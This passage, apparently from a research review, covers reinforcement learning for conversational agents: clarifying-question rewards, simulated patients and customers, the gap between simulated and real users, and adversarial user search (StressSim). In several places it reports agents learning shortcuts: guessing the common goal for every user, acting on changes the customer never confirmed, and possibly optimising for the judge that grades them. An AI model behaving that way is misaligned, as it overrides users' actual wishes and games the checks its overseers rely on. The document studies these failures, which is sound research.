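| 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Asking all three questions beats guessing when $1-3c>0.125$, or $c$ is below 7/24 (about 0.29). Above that, the best policy is to ask nothing. Stopping after one or two questions is never best, because the first answer adds only 0.125 to the chance of success and the third adds 0.5.

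This all-or-nothing pattern can keep an agent from learning to ask questions. At $c=0.2$, asking three questions would earn 0.40. But if an agent that normally guesses asks one question and then guesses, its expected reward falls from 0.125 to 0.05, so training makes it less likely to ask. A warm start helps if the example conversations show the agent asking everything it needs to.

Actual turn penalties are often much smaller. In Su and colleagues' restaurant system, the equivalent of $c$ was 0.05. But a modest penalty can still discourage questions if some goals are much more common than others.

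Suppose 90% of diners want a cheap table in the north tonight, and $c$ is 0.1. Booking that table immediately earns 0.9 on average, while asking all three questions earns 0.7. Asking only some of the questions also earns less than 0.9, because the first question subtracts 0.1 and a single yes/no answer can't always identify which of the eight goals is right. The agent therefore learns to book the popular table for everyone, and does so more consistently with more training, even though one diner in ten gets the wrong booking.

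Designers influence whether the agent asks or guesses when they choose how often each goal appears in training and how large the penalty per turn is, even if they make those choices for other reasons. A task list copied from real traffic consists mostly of common requests, so it can teach an agent to ignore unusual ones. Spreading the goals evenly protects people with unusual requests but leads to some unnecessary questions for everyone else. With the skewed goals above, asking all three questions would beat guessing only if the penalty per turn were below 1/30. Designers could also penalize wrong bookings, and a penalty of 2 points or more for each would reduce the reward for guessing to 0.7 or less. Reporting success separately for common and rare goals would reveal the problem, which an overall success rate of 90% hides.

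### Charging more for bad questions

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) penalized each question according to how much effort it required from the user, rather than applying a flat penalty per turn. They took descriptions of software bugs, averaging 194 words, and had a language model shorten them to about 11. The agent had to find the functions that needed changing from the short version, while the simulated user, GPT-5-Nano, had the full description.

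The agent gained 0.05 if the full description answered all its questions. It lost 0.1 for each question that the user had to refuse because the answer wasn't there, and 0.5 for each one that would send the user off to do extra work, such as inspecting code. It also earned reward for completing the task and for respecting the user's preferences, such as answering only multiple-choice questions. In preliminary experiments, the pricing had a large effect:

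| Reward for questions | Questions asked | Good questions | Share that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51% |
| Penalties only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 90% |
| Penalties and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 93% |

The penalties removed most of the bad questions, but also more than half of the good ones. Some of those good questions may have been unnecessary, since the calculation above suggests that a question isn't needed if its answer wouldn't change the outcome.

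Sun and colleagues then trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance. Training raised the share of vague tasks in which it asked questions from half to all, and it still rarely asked when given the full description. On vague tasks, its F1 score, which rewards finding the right functions and penalizes wrong ones, rose from 38.6 to 56.3. Before training, letting the model ask questions had brought no improvement. A version rewarded only for completing the task scored 56.8, so the penalties for questions mainly affected which ones the agent asked, not whether it succeeded.

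The agent clearly learned to tell vague requests from detailed ones, but this was easy because the detailed ones were over ten times as long. The training prompts were also unbalanced, with twelve in every thirteen being vague. A detailed request with one crucial fact missing would be a harder test.

In a study with 33 programmers, the trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the other models. Participants thought the number of questions was about right in 79% of its sessions. They gave it an average overall rating of 3.75, close to GPT-5's 3.79 and above the untrained model's 3.45. But it resolved 71% of the problems, about the same as the untrained model (70%) and well below GPT-5 (85%). Some participants complained that its questions were generic, or that it went in circles when they couldn't supply a detail. The participants could see the full bug description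 and the correct fix, so they knew more than many real users would.

### Interviewing simulated patients

In medicine, a wrong guess can do far more harm than an extra question. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to interview simulated patients and then submit a diagnosis and a treatment plan. One patient, Wendi, is 33 and has swollen lips. If the agent asks about her medicines, she mentions "a blood pressure pill", but her instructions let her name it only if the agent specifically asks which one it is. A general question about her medical history doesn't reveal the name. The pill is lisinopril, which she started two weeks ago and which is causing the swelling. In a sample training conversation, the agent asked for the exact name and made the right diagnosis.

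The reward ranges from −3 to 3 and comes mostly from a judge model that grades the interview, the diagnosis and the treatment plan. A penalty of 0.1 begins at turn 30 and grows to 1.0 at turn 40. Liévin and colleagues added it because without it the agent worked through exhaustive lists of symptoms. A separate group of scenarios has difficult patients, who may, for example, play down an emergency. In these scenarios, the agent loses 2 points for missing a critical question and 3 for missing a danger sign.

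The researchers also drew the patients' complaints evenly from 81 conditions, regardless of how common each one is. The example of the eight diners suggests that all these choices should encourage questions, and the agent's median interview did grow from about 18 turns to 23 after 100 training steps.

On 200 new cases with difficult patients, the share in which the agent missed a critical question fell from 65.5% to 43.5%, and the share in which it missed a danger sign fell from 45.5% to 31.5%. On 200 ordinary cases, its score for asking about the patient's social circumstances and lifestyle doubled from 1.3 to 2.6 out of 5. The share of good diagnoses was already high and rose only from 86.4% to 88.4%, which is within the margin of error. The same judging system supplied the training reward and these scores, so the agent may partly have learned to do what that system scores highly.

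In a more independent test, clinicians compared the trained and untrained agents on 97 telehealth cases from outside the training set, without knowing which agent was which. They preferred the trained agent overall in 87.6% of cases, for the completeness of its information gathering in 90.7%, and for its treatment plan in 75.3%. The cases were written scenarios, and whether real patients would fare better remains untested. Liévin and colleagues say that trials with real patients are necessary.

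### Noticing, choosing and using

Asking well takes at least three skills: noticing that information is missing, choosing a question that will elicit it, and using the answer. Wendi's interview mainly tests whether the agent can choose the right question, since any doctor knows that a new patient's history is missing. In the programmers' study, people liked the trained agent's questions, but its success rate hardly changed, which suggests that it was still poor at using the answers.

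The clearest evidence on noticing comes from *MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the delivery company Meituan. The researchers first trained Qwen3 models to imitate about 2,000 example conversations, then trained them with RL on 165 shop and airline tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the customer. The agent received a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for asking questions and a limit of 30 turns. The researchers dropped τ-bench's check on what the agent tells the customer because they found that it interfered with learning to use the tools.

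The combined training raised the largest model's score on τ²-bench's shop tasks from 50.2 to 67.3. During RL, conversations grew to an average of 21 to 23 turns, while replies stayed about the same length. The extra turns could be questions, database searches or both.

A separate benchmark, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, includes tasks where the request lacks a detail that a tool needs. The table shows the percentage that each model handled correctly:

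| Model | Before training | After imitation | After imitation and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0 | 16.5 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 16.0 | 21.5 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.0 | 28.5 | 30.0 |

Most of the improvement came from imitation. Zhao and colleagues also trained the 32-billion-parameter model with RL alone, and its score on τ²-bench's shop tasks rose to 61.6, but its score on requests with missing details stayed at 20.0. So an agent can get much better at completing tasks for a simulated customer without getting any better at handling incomplete requests elsewhere. A plausible reason is that τ-bench's customer is cooperative and the shop's rules specify much of what the agent has to find out.

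### When part of the answer gets lost

*Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the customer is less informative. The software splits each reply from the simulated user into sentences and randomly replaces some of them with a marker that means "inaudible". For example, a customer asks to return a water bottle, gives the order number and says where to send the refund. If the sentence with the order number is missing, the agent has to ask for the number again or look it up. The simulated user doesn't know what the agent missed, and its opening message always arrives complete. The customer's goal and the reward stay the same, so the experiment isolates the effect of the lost sentences.

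The researchers trained two small Qwen3.5 models with GRPO, some with complete replies and some with masked ones, and tested each agent under every condition. They used the shop tasks from τ²-bench and ToolWOZ, a set of tasks that involve booking restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions. These are the success rates for the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Training | τ²-bench, complete replies | τ²-bench, 40% masked | ToolWOZ, complete replies | ToolWOZ, 40% masked |
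|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Complete replies | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 20% masked | 45.1% | 40.2% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| 40% masked | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Masking hurt every agent, and training with masked replies didn't reliably help. The best result in the last column is 2.5 points higher than that of the agent trained on complete replies, but results differed by up to 6.1 points when Bao and colleagues repeated one training set-up three times with the smaller model. Mixing masking levels or increasing them gradually didn't reliably help either. The smaller model's results on τ²-bench were noisier. There, the agent trained with 40% masking scored 5.6 points higher on masked replies than the one trained on complete replies, but this difference could still be due to chance.

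Bao and colleagues tested whether the agents were asking too little by adding a prompt on ToolWOZ. It said that the customer's reply might be incomplete and that the agent should ask for a repeat before using a tool. The agents asked five times as often after a masked reply, but success changed by +1.9 points for an untrained agent and −1.2 for a trained one, both within the noise.

The researchers then picked 150 moments where the mask seemed to have removed something the task required. They continued each conversation in several ways and compared the average reward with that of leaving the gap alone:

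| What happened next | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The agent got the original reply | 11.0 |
| The agent asked for a repeat once, at that moment | 4.5 |
| The agent learned which booking details were missing | 1.5 |
| The agent asked every time something was masked | 1.3 |

Asking one well-timed question helped more than asking constantly. However, an audit found that only 105 of the 150 moments were labelled correctly. In those 105, restoring the reply gained 11.8 points and asking once gained 3.0, so the question recovered only about a quarter of the loss. Telling the agent what was missing also helped little, which suggests that noticing a gap isn't enough if the agent can't act on it. The labelling errors weaken that comparison, since no required booking detail was missing in 39 of the conversations.

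The agents weren't good at noticing missing details either. When asked to list the details they still needed, the 4-billion-parameter agents listed 62–65% of the missing ones, but also 53–58% of those they had already received. The much larger model that played the user, gpt-oss-120b, listed 75% of the missing details and 2% of those already received. These figures rely on the same imperfect labels. Gaps would be harder to notice with real users, who leave no "inaudible" marker when they forget to mention a detail.

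On τ²-bench, asking too few questions explained even less of the loss from masking. When the mask removed something like an order number or an email address, the agent asked about it 76% of the time and nearly always got it. The agent trained on complete replies lost 12.7 points to masking, and Bao and colleagues estimate that only about one of those points came from losing such details. They suspect that the agents lose track of which requirements are still open, but their experiments don't establish what caused the rest of the loss.

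Training also taught the agents to skip some questions. When the mask hid the customer's "yes" to a proposed change, the untrained 4-billion-parameter agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead with the change 18% of the time. After training with complete replies, it went ahead 78% of the time. In these shop tasks, the reward depends only on the final database, and simulated customers presumably say yes nearly every time, so asking again rarely improves the score and the agent usually acts on the most likely answer.

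### Comparing agents in the same situation

Bao and colleagues also tried giving the agent a bonus of 0.1 for asking about missing information. The bonus changed neither the agent's behaviour nor its success rate, and 36% of the bonuses went to routine questions after the opening message. They had more success with a better way to assign credit, *state-grouped policy optimization* (STAGPO).

Before each action, the agent writes a short record that the user doesn't see. The record covers what the task needs, what information is missing, and how the agent is filling the gap, including its last three tool calls and their results. The training software then looks for turns where different attempts at the same task reached the same situation. On ToolWOZ, two turns match if the agent is working on the same kind of booking and the same next step, knows the same types of detail, and got the same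 type of result from its last tool call. If turns from at least three attempts match, the software compares what happened afterwards.

A turn $t$ in a conversation of $T$ turns with final reward $R$ gets a discounted reward of $0.95^{T-t}R$. If $\bar G$ is the average of these among the matching turns, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the final rewards for all attempts at the task, then the turn's advantage is

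$$A_{i,t}=A_i+\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{0.95^{T_i-t}R_i-\bar G}{\sigma},\,-3,\,3\right)$$

where $A_i$ is the usual GRPO advantage for the whole conversation. Suppose three attempts at the diner's task all know the area and the price but not the evening. Half of all attempts at the task succeed, so $\sigma=0.5$ and $A_i$ is +1 or −1:

| Next move | Result | Discounted reward | Extra advantage | Total |
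|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which evening | Success three turns later | 0.857 | +0.63 | +1.63 |
| Books without asking | Failure | 0 | −1.09 | −2.09 |
| Asks which evening | Success five turns later | 0.774 | +0.46 | +1.46 |

Ordinary GRPO would give these turns +1, −1 and +1. STAGPO widens the gap between the scores for asking and guessing when the choice matters. It doesn't fully solve the credit problem, because a good question still gets a below-average score if the agent makes a fatal mistake later.

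The next table shows how the 2-billion-parameter model did on ToolWOZ after training with 40% of sentences masked. The warm start used 33 of the model's own successful conversations. InfoPO, Kong and colleagues' method, rewards answers that change what the agent does next.

| Training | Warm start | Complete replies | 40% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.0% | 40.7% |
| GRPO | no | 78.7% | 72.0% |
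| InfoPO | no | 78.3% | 74.0% |
| STAGPO | no | 74.8% | 67.1% |
| GRPO | yes | 70.5% | 62.5% |
| GRPO with the written record | yes | 69.0% | 60.1% |
| STAGPO | yes | 84.1% | 76.8% |

Writing the record didn't help on its own, so the benefit comes from using it to compare turns. That comparison depends on the warm start, after which different attempts produced matching records more often. With masked replies, the final STAGPO agent asked more questions than the agents Bao and colleagues compared it with. It still needed fewer user replies per conversation (5.9, against 7.3 to 10.3 for the others), which suggests that its questions were also better chosen.

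Three STAGPO runs with the warm start scored between 75.7% and 77.4% with masked replies, and three GRPO runs without it scored between 69.1% and 75.2%. The ranges don't overlap, but InfoPO's 74.0% comes from a single run. The 4-billion-parameter model was also trained once per method, and it scored 81.5% with STAGPO and 77.9% with InfoPO.

On τ²-bench with masked replies, the smaller STAGPO agent scored 40.6%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO with the same warm start and 24.0% for GRPO without one. The test had only 24 tasks, and STAGPO also received partial credit for failed conversations on this benchmark.

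Training on incomplete (masked) replies may not add much. When tested on ToolWOZ with masked replies, STAGPO agents trained only on complete replies scored 72.9% with the smaller model and 80.8% with the larger. Training with masked replies raised the score by about 4 points for the smaller model and less than 1 for the larger, so most of the larger model's improvement over GRPO seems to come from better credit assignment.

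## Do skills learned with a simulated user carry over to people?

Nearly all of these agents' scores come from conversations with simulated users. The difference between how well an agent performs with simulated users and with people is called the *sim-to-real gap*, a term from robotics. The easiest way to study it is to compare how simulated and real users behave with the same agent. A more direct test is to train agents with different simulators and then have people use them.

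### People say less and push back more

In one τ-bench task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. Hindustan Times' *When AI plays the customer* describes a person playing the part. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" when asked for a name and ZIP code, and said they weren't sure when asked which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, replied in a full sentence, finished in three turns and thanked the agent.

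The exchange comes from a study at Carnegie Mellon University. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's 165 airline and shop tasks, and compared them with 31 simulators on the same tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2. GPT-4o's messages differed from people's in several ways:

| Share of the user's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
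|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated users also tended to volunteer details early. A person might open by saying they need help with a return, while a simulator might give a full name, an email address, an order number and a date. When something went wrong, people sometimes complained or blamed the agent, while simulators were more likely to suggest trying something else. The researchers counted these reactions by matching words across all messages, so some of them were not responses to an error by the agent.

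To summarize such differences, they compare a simulator's average $M$ on each feature with the human average $H$:

$$\text{similarity}=100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

GPT-4o scores $100\times2/30\approx7$ on short messages and about 48 on polite ones. The full index runs from 0 to 100 and combines four groups of these features with two other measures, which compare the agent's success rates and the users' ratings of the agent between simulated and real users. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. Because the formula compares averages, a simulator could score well on a feature even if all its users behaved alike and real users varied widely.

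More capable models weren't reliably better at playing the user. A more elaborate prompt didn't help either in one small test. The researchers wrote GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings, and its index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Some features became more like people's and others less.

### Success rates and ratings

GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Zhou, Sun and colleagues describe these simulators as an "easy mode" for the agent.

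Some participants probably strayed from the written task, as the paid callers did in the Cambridge restaurant experiments, and the check counts this against the agent. A simulator that recites its instructions strays less often, so this may explain part of the lower success rate with people. The rest comes from conversations that were harder for the agent.

The participants' verdicts suggest that users often disagree with the check. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The reward therefore barely predicts whether the customer thought the task was done. Neither measure is perfect, since participants can't see the database. But an agent that learns to earn this reward more often may not leave more customers satisfied.

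Simulated users' ratings had a different bias. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, on a scale with only a few steps, and its own willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. An agent trained with a simulated user's ratings as the reward could be rewarded for conversations that people find robotic.

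### Errors that depend on the task and the speaker

*Lost in Simulation* found that tests with a simulated user overestimated an agent's success with people on some tasks and underestimated it on others, so developers can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount. The researchers ran τ-bench's shop tasks five times each with GPT-4o as both agent and user. They then picked 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five, and had people from four countries attempt them with the same agent.

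On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8% of US participants. On tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Averaged over the six levels, its success rate was 45.2%, against 50% with the simulated user, so the overall rates were fairly close even though the rates at individual levels were not. Some of the mismatch at the extremes is a selection effect. A task with a true success rate of 15% has a 44% chance of producing five failures in a row, so some of the tasks that seemed impossible with the simulated user probably failed all five times by chance.

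The agent also succeeded more often with participants who spoke Standard American English (50.6%) than with those who spoke African American Vernacular English (39.4%). Among participants aged 55 or over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 people. The simulated user's results were closer to those of Standard American English speakers at every age. The differences between participants from India, Kenya and Nigeria were small and not statistically significant.

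These results concern evaluation, but training has the same weakness. An agent that practises with one model experiences only one way of speaking, and the reward doesn't show that the agent serves some customers worse. Results also depend on which model plays the user. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the user raised the same agent's success rate across all the shop tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%.

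### Customers who decide not to buy

A τ-bench customer has a fixed goal and normally pursues it to the end. In sales, the customer may not want anything, and finding that out is part of the agent's job. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), Liang Chen studied 2,790 exchanges between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customer paid in 793 of them. Chen gave simulators the same conversation histories and compared their next replies with the real customers' replies.

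The simulators imitated eventual buyers well, but not people who left without buying. Hindustan Times reports that simulated non-buyers resisted in 13.5% of replies, compared with 25.1% for real ones, and deliberated, for example by asking about the price, in 40.1%, compared with 21.9%. After a sales pitch, simulated customers deliberated 75.2% of the time and real ones 45.3%. The simulated customers kept the conversation going when real ones would have stopped, but they didn't invent purchases.

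When Chen told the simulators that they could disengage, the overall bias became five times smaller. But the simulators resisted more in general, including when they played people who went on to buy. The prompt changed how often they lost interest, but it didn't help them identify which customers would lose interest.

Chen didn't train an agent on these simulators. But if such an agent were rewarded for keeping customers interested, pressing them would seem to work much better in training than it does in reality. The concern is smaller for bookings and returns, but real diners also hang up when asked too many questions, so a simulator that never hangs up makes asking look safer than it is.

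### Changing only the simulator

A simulator can be unrealistic and still teach useful skills, so comparing its behaviour with that of real people can't settle whether training transfers. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more directly. They trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users, kept everything else the same, and then had people use some of the assistants.

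Each hidden goal was a language model's summary of what a user had wanted in a conversation from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The simulated user and two judge models received this goal, while the assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, received only the conversation, which lasted at most five rounds. The judges scored each finished conversation from 0 to 10, and the assistant was trained with GRPO to raise their average score.

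All four simulated users were based on the same 14-billion-parameter model. Three were role-playing simulators. The first had only a goal and an instruction to act as a human user, the second began each conversation with a real user's opening message, and the third had a persona, such as an impatient person who wants quick answers. The fourth was a simulator fine-tuned to predict what WildChat's users wrote next.

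The researchers tested every assistant on WildBench, a set of real requests with checklists that Naous and colleagues also used. For the human test, they recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. On each of at least five turns, participants saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side and chose the better reply, and the conversation continued from there.

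| Simulated user in training | Checklist items met | Wins against the untrained assistant, WildBench | Wins against the untrained assistant, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | | |
| Role-playing | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-playing with a real opening message | 56.6% | 59.9% | |
| Role-playing with a persona | 57.7% | 61.3% | |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |

People had no detectable preference for the assistant trained with the basic role-playing simulator over the untrained one. The 95% confidence interval for how often they chose the trained one runs from 46.5% to 54.9%, so a small benefit is still possible. They chose the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator over the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and over the one trained with the role-playing simulator 57.3% of the time, with both confidence intervals entirely above 50%.

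Participants often called the replies of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulated user more personal and more attentive to context, though some found them too long or thought they didn't follow format instructions well. On the WildBench checklists, the assistant improved most on cultural sensitivity and neutrality, specific detail, and clarity. The researchers detected no change in numerical accuracy, correct code, or keeping to a requested length and format. It beat the role-play-trained assistant by 12.9 points in creative writing, but the two didn't differ significantly in mathematics and coding. Training with a better simulated user seems to have improved how the assistant dealt with people without making it better at solving problems.

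A larger role-playing model didn't help. Assistants trained with persona-prompted simulators based on three different models (two with 14 billion parameters and one with 32 billion) beat the untrained assistant on WildBench between 60.0% and 63.3% of the time, and the differences weren't significant. Fine-tuned simulators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters produced win rates of 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0%, so almost all of the improvement came from the step to 32 billion. Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger model trained on real users' messages learns their variety more faithfully, while a larger role-playing model only becomes more fluent.

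### How far the result reaches

WildBench favours the fine-tuned simulator because the benchmark and the simulator's training data both come from WildChat, though from different conversations. The study with 283 people doesn't have this problem, so its smaller differences are probably a better guide to how well the skills carry over to people.

That study measured which reply people preferred, not whether the assistant worked out what they wanted. A person writing a blog post has no hidden specification that a program could check afterwards. The assistant was also small by current standards, and its reward came from judges. Suh and colleagues list task environments like τ-bench as future work.

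The study also doesn't rule out that role-playing simulators can teach skills people notice. Wu and colleagues' CollabLLM trained with a prompted GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user and still raised people's satisfaction. It was a larger assistant, and its reward explicitly favoured interactivity, which participants could easily notice in conversation. Suh and colleagues used a weaker model for their basic role-playing simulator, and a more general reward.

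It is also uncertain whether fine-tuning on chat logs would help with customer service. Four of the 31 simulators in the Carnegie Mellon comparison were specialized models for imitating people or playing characters. One of them, UserLM-8B, learned from WildChat in much the same way and scored only 62.0 on the index. It used 4.8 names, numbers and other identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. GPT-5.2 succeeded less often with all four specialized models than with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

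### Testing with a user the agent hasn't met

Studies with people are slow, so researchers often test an agent with a different simulator from the one it trained with. If the agent has learned only what works with the first simulator, its score should drop.

In 2005, Jost Schatzmann and colleagues trained dialogue policies with several statistical user models and tested each policy with the other user models. A policy trained with a crude user model could do well with that model but fail with a more sophisticated one. They concluded that researchers shouldn't trust results from testing a policy with the same user model it trained with.

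Suh and colleagues did the same with their assistants. They also added a fifth simulator, which they fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations and kept out of training. The scores are the judges' ratings, rescaled to 100:

| Tested with | Untrained | Trained with role-playing | Trained with a real opening | Trained with a persona | Trained with fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
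| Role-playing, real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-playing, persona | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

All four trained assistants score about the same in the first row, but they differ by almost 10 points in the last. A developer who tested only with the basic role-playing simulator would have seen no sign that the choice of training partner mattered. The researchers also compared two assistants turn by turn, with the fine-tuned simulator playing the user. Both scored lower in later turns, but the score of the one trained with the role-playing simulator fell faster, which widened the gap between them.

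The test ranks the assistants in the same order as WildBench, and it matches people's ranking of the two assistants they tried. But it exaggerates how much the assistants improved. The assistant trained with the basic role-playing simulator scored 12 points higher than the untrained one when tested with the fine-tuned simulator, but people didn't prefer it to the untrained one. The training reward and these scores both came from the same kind of judge rating, so testing with a new simulator can reveal overfitting to the old simulator but not to the judges.

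### A simulator designed for training

*MIMESIS*, from researchers at Meta, tries to make simulated users that are realistic and can also follow a task. It trains simulators with 4 and 9 billion parameters in three stages. First, the models learned to predict the user's next message in 21.2 million examples from 62 collections of conversations. Next, they learned to write a private thought before each message, using 2,155 conversations in which people had also reported why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. The last stage was RL on 24 tasks, including behaving like a difficult customer.

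For that task, the researchers used a language model to find patterns in the 2,155 conversations that make users hard to serve, and grouped them into 13. The most common was judging a reply by a standard that the user never stated. Others were adding requirements after the assistant had made progress and leaving clarifying questions unanswered. In each practice conversation, the simulator had a customer-service scenario and usually one of these behaviours to act out. A third of the scenarios had none, so that it would also learn to be cooperative. A judge scored whether the behaviour appeared ($e$), whether it came at a sensible moment ($p$), whether the user sounded natural ($n$), and whether the user kept to the facts of the task ($c$):

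$$r=\frac{2e+1.5p+n+0.5c}{5}$$

The simulator received half the reward if it announced the behaviour instead of showing it, for example by saying "as a frustrated customer, I will now...". At first, 41% of the larger model's conversations had this fault, but it had largely disappeared after 50 training steps. Adding the difficult-customer task raised the simulator's score on a five-part version of the Carnegie Mellon index from 73.9 to 80.2. Keeping to the facts has the smallest weight in the formula, so a simulator can receive a high reward even if it gets a detail of the task wrong.

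The paper also reports that a fixed GPT-5.5 agent succeeds on τ-bench 63.6% of the time with real users and 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when a frontier model plays the user. With small models that had no extra training, the agent succeeds about 15 points less often than with people. With every specially trained simulator, its success rate is within 10.3 points of its rate with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues obtained the same 63.6% with real users when GPT-5.2 was the agent. If the paper's figure comes from their conversations, part of the roughly 20-point gap between real users and frontier models comes from using a newer agent rather than from easier users.

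Despite the closer success rates, a judge on another benchmark could still tell the simulator's conversations from human ones most of the time. The judge's accuracy was 38.7 points away from chance, the smallest gap for any model in the comparison.

The researchers trained the language model Qwen3-8B in Qian and colleagues' environments, once with GPT-5.5 as the user and once with the 9-billion-parameter MIMESIS. They then tested both agents in eight environments with nine other simulators. The agent trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine, by 1.5 to 4.6 points, and averaged 29.5 compared with 26.1. Five of the nine were frontier models, so training with a difficult user didn't make the agent worse with cooperative ones. But all nine were language models, and in Suh and colleagues' experiment, an agent that gained 12 points with an unfamiliar simulator showed no detectable gain with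 people. A gain of 3 or 4 points here is therefore weak evidence about how the agent would do with people.

### Turning the user's thoughts into coaching

*MIMESIS* also uses the simulator's private thoughts as a training signal, in a method called *coached on-policy self-distillation*. After a conversation, a coaching model reads each of the agent's replies, along with the thought it provoked and the user's next message, and writes a short note $c_t$ on how the reply could have been better. Suppose the agent answers "I need somewhere to eat" with a list of five restaurants, and the user thinks they all look expensive. The note might be to ask about the budget first.

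The software computes the probability of each token $y_k$ in the original reply twice, with and without the note in the agent's input. The token gets the weight

$$w_k=\mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(5\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid h_t,c_t,y_{<k})-\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid h_t,y_{<k})\big]\Big)$$

A token's weight is 0.97 if the note doubles the token's probability, 0.5 if the note leaves it unchanged, and 0.03 if the note halves it. Training then raises each token's probability in proportion to its weight, in addition to the usual GRPO update. The notes are privileged information, like the reference code in SWEET-RL.

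The method can only reweight what the agent wrote. In the diner's case, the words of the restaurant list are reinforced only a little, and the better question isn't reinforced at all because it isn't in the reply. The extra term also never lowers a token's probability directly. With MIMESIS as the training user, coaching raised the average score with the nine test simulators from 29.5 to 31.1, with gains ranging from 0.2 to 2.6 points. The coach's advice is also only as good as the simulator's thoughts, which are a model's guesses about what a person would think.

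### Keeping real conversations in the loop

A simulator trained on old conversations may become less realistic as the agent improves, because the people in those conversations were responding to a different assistant. Suh and colleagues raise this problem and suggest retraining the simulator as the agent changes.

An earlier method, Deep Dyna-Q, was built around this kind of retraining. Baolin Peng and colleagues published it in 2018 for agents that book cinema tickets. Each conversation with a real user trains the agent directly and also trains a *world model*, a neural network that learns to predict how the user responds. The agent then practises with the world model in several simulated conversations before the next real one. This simulated user keeps adjusting to the current agent. In many of the experiments, however, a rule-based simulator stood in for the real user.

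Early in training, the world model has seen few conversations and predicts users badly, so too much practice with it can teach the agent to respond to behavior that real users don't show. Conversations with real people can correct the world model, but including enough of them is harder with present-day agents, which need tens of thousands of conversations for one training run.

### Searching for users who make the agent fail

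When developers can't test an agent with people, they can at least make the simulated test harder. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) presents StressSim, which searches for user behavior that makes a particular agent fail without changing what the user wants.

Their simulated user has three parts, each played by a language model. A tracker follows which parts of the goal are complete, a planner decides what the user should do next, and a generator writes the message. Only the planner's instructions change. StressSim tries a set of instructions in conversation, keeps those that cause the most trouble, and has a language model write variations on them. It repeats this for four rounds, with 20 conversations per task. If the task has $m$ parts, and $S_j$ is 1 when the agent completes part $j$, the instructions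 score

$$-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}S_j-5(1-C)$$

where $C$ is 1 if the conversation is valid and 0 otherwise. The first term is never lower than −1, so an invalid conversation always scores worse than a valid one. A valid user gives all the information the task requires, sounds natural, doesn't contradict or endlessly repeat themselves, and genuinely tries to reach the goal. Our diner could wait until the agent is about to book before mentioning that there will be four people. A diner who never mentions the party size would be invalid, because no agent could then make the right booking.

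On 50 of τ-bench's shop tasks, the optimized users lowered success on a single attempt and, more sharply, the chance of succeeding four times in a row:

| Agent | One attempt, ordinary user | One attempt, StressSim | Four in a row, ordinary user | Four in a row, StressSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 55.2% | 27.2% | 32.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58.8% | 38.4% | 32.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.0% | 33.2% | 29.6% | 11.2% |

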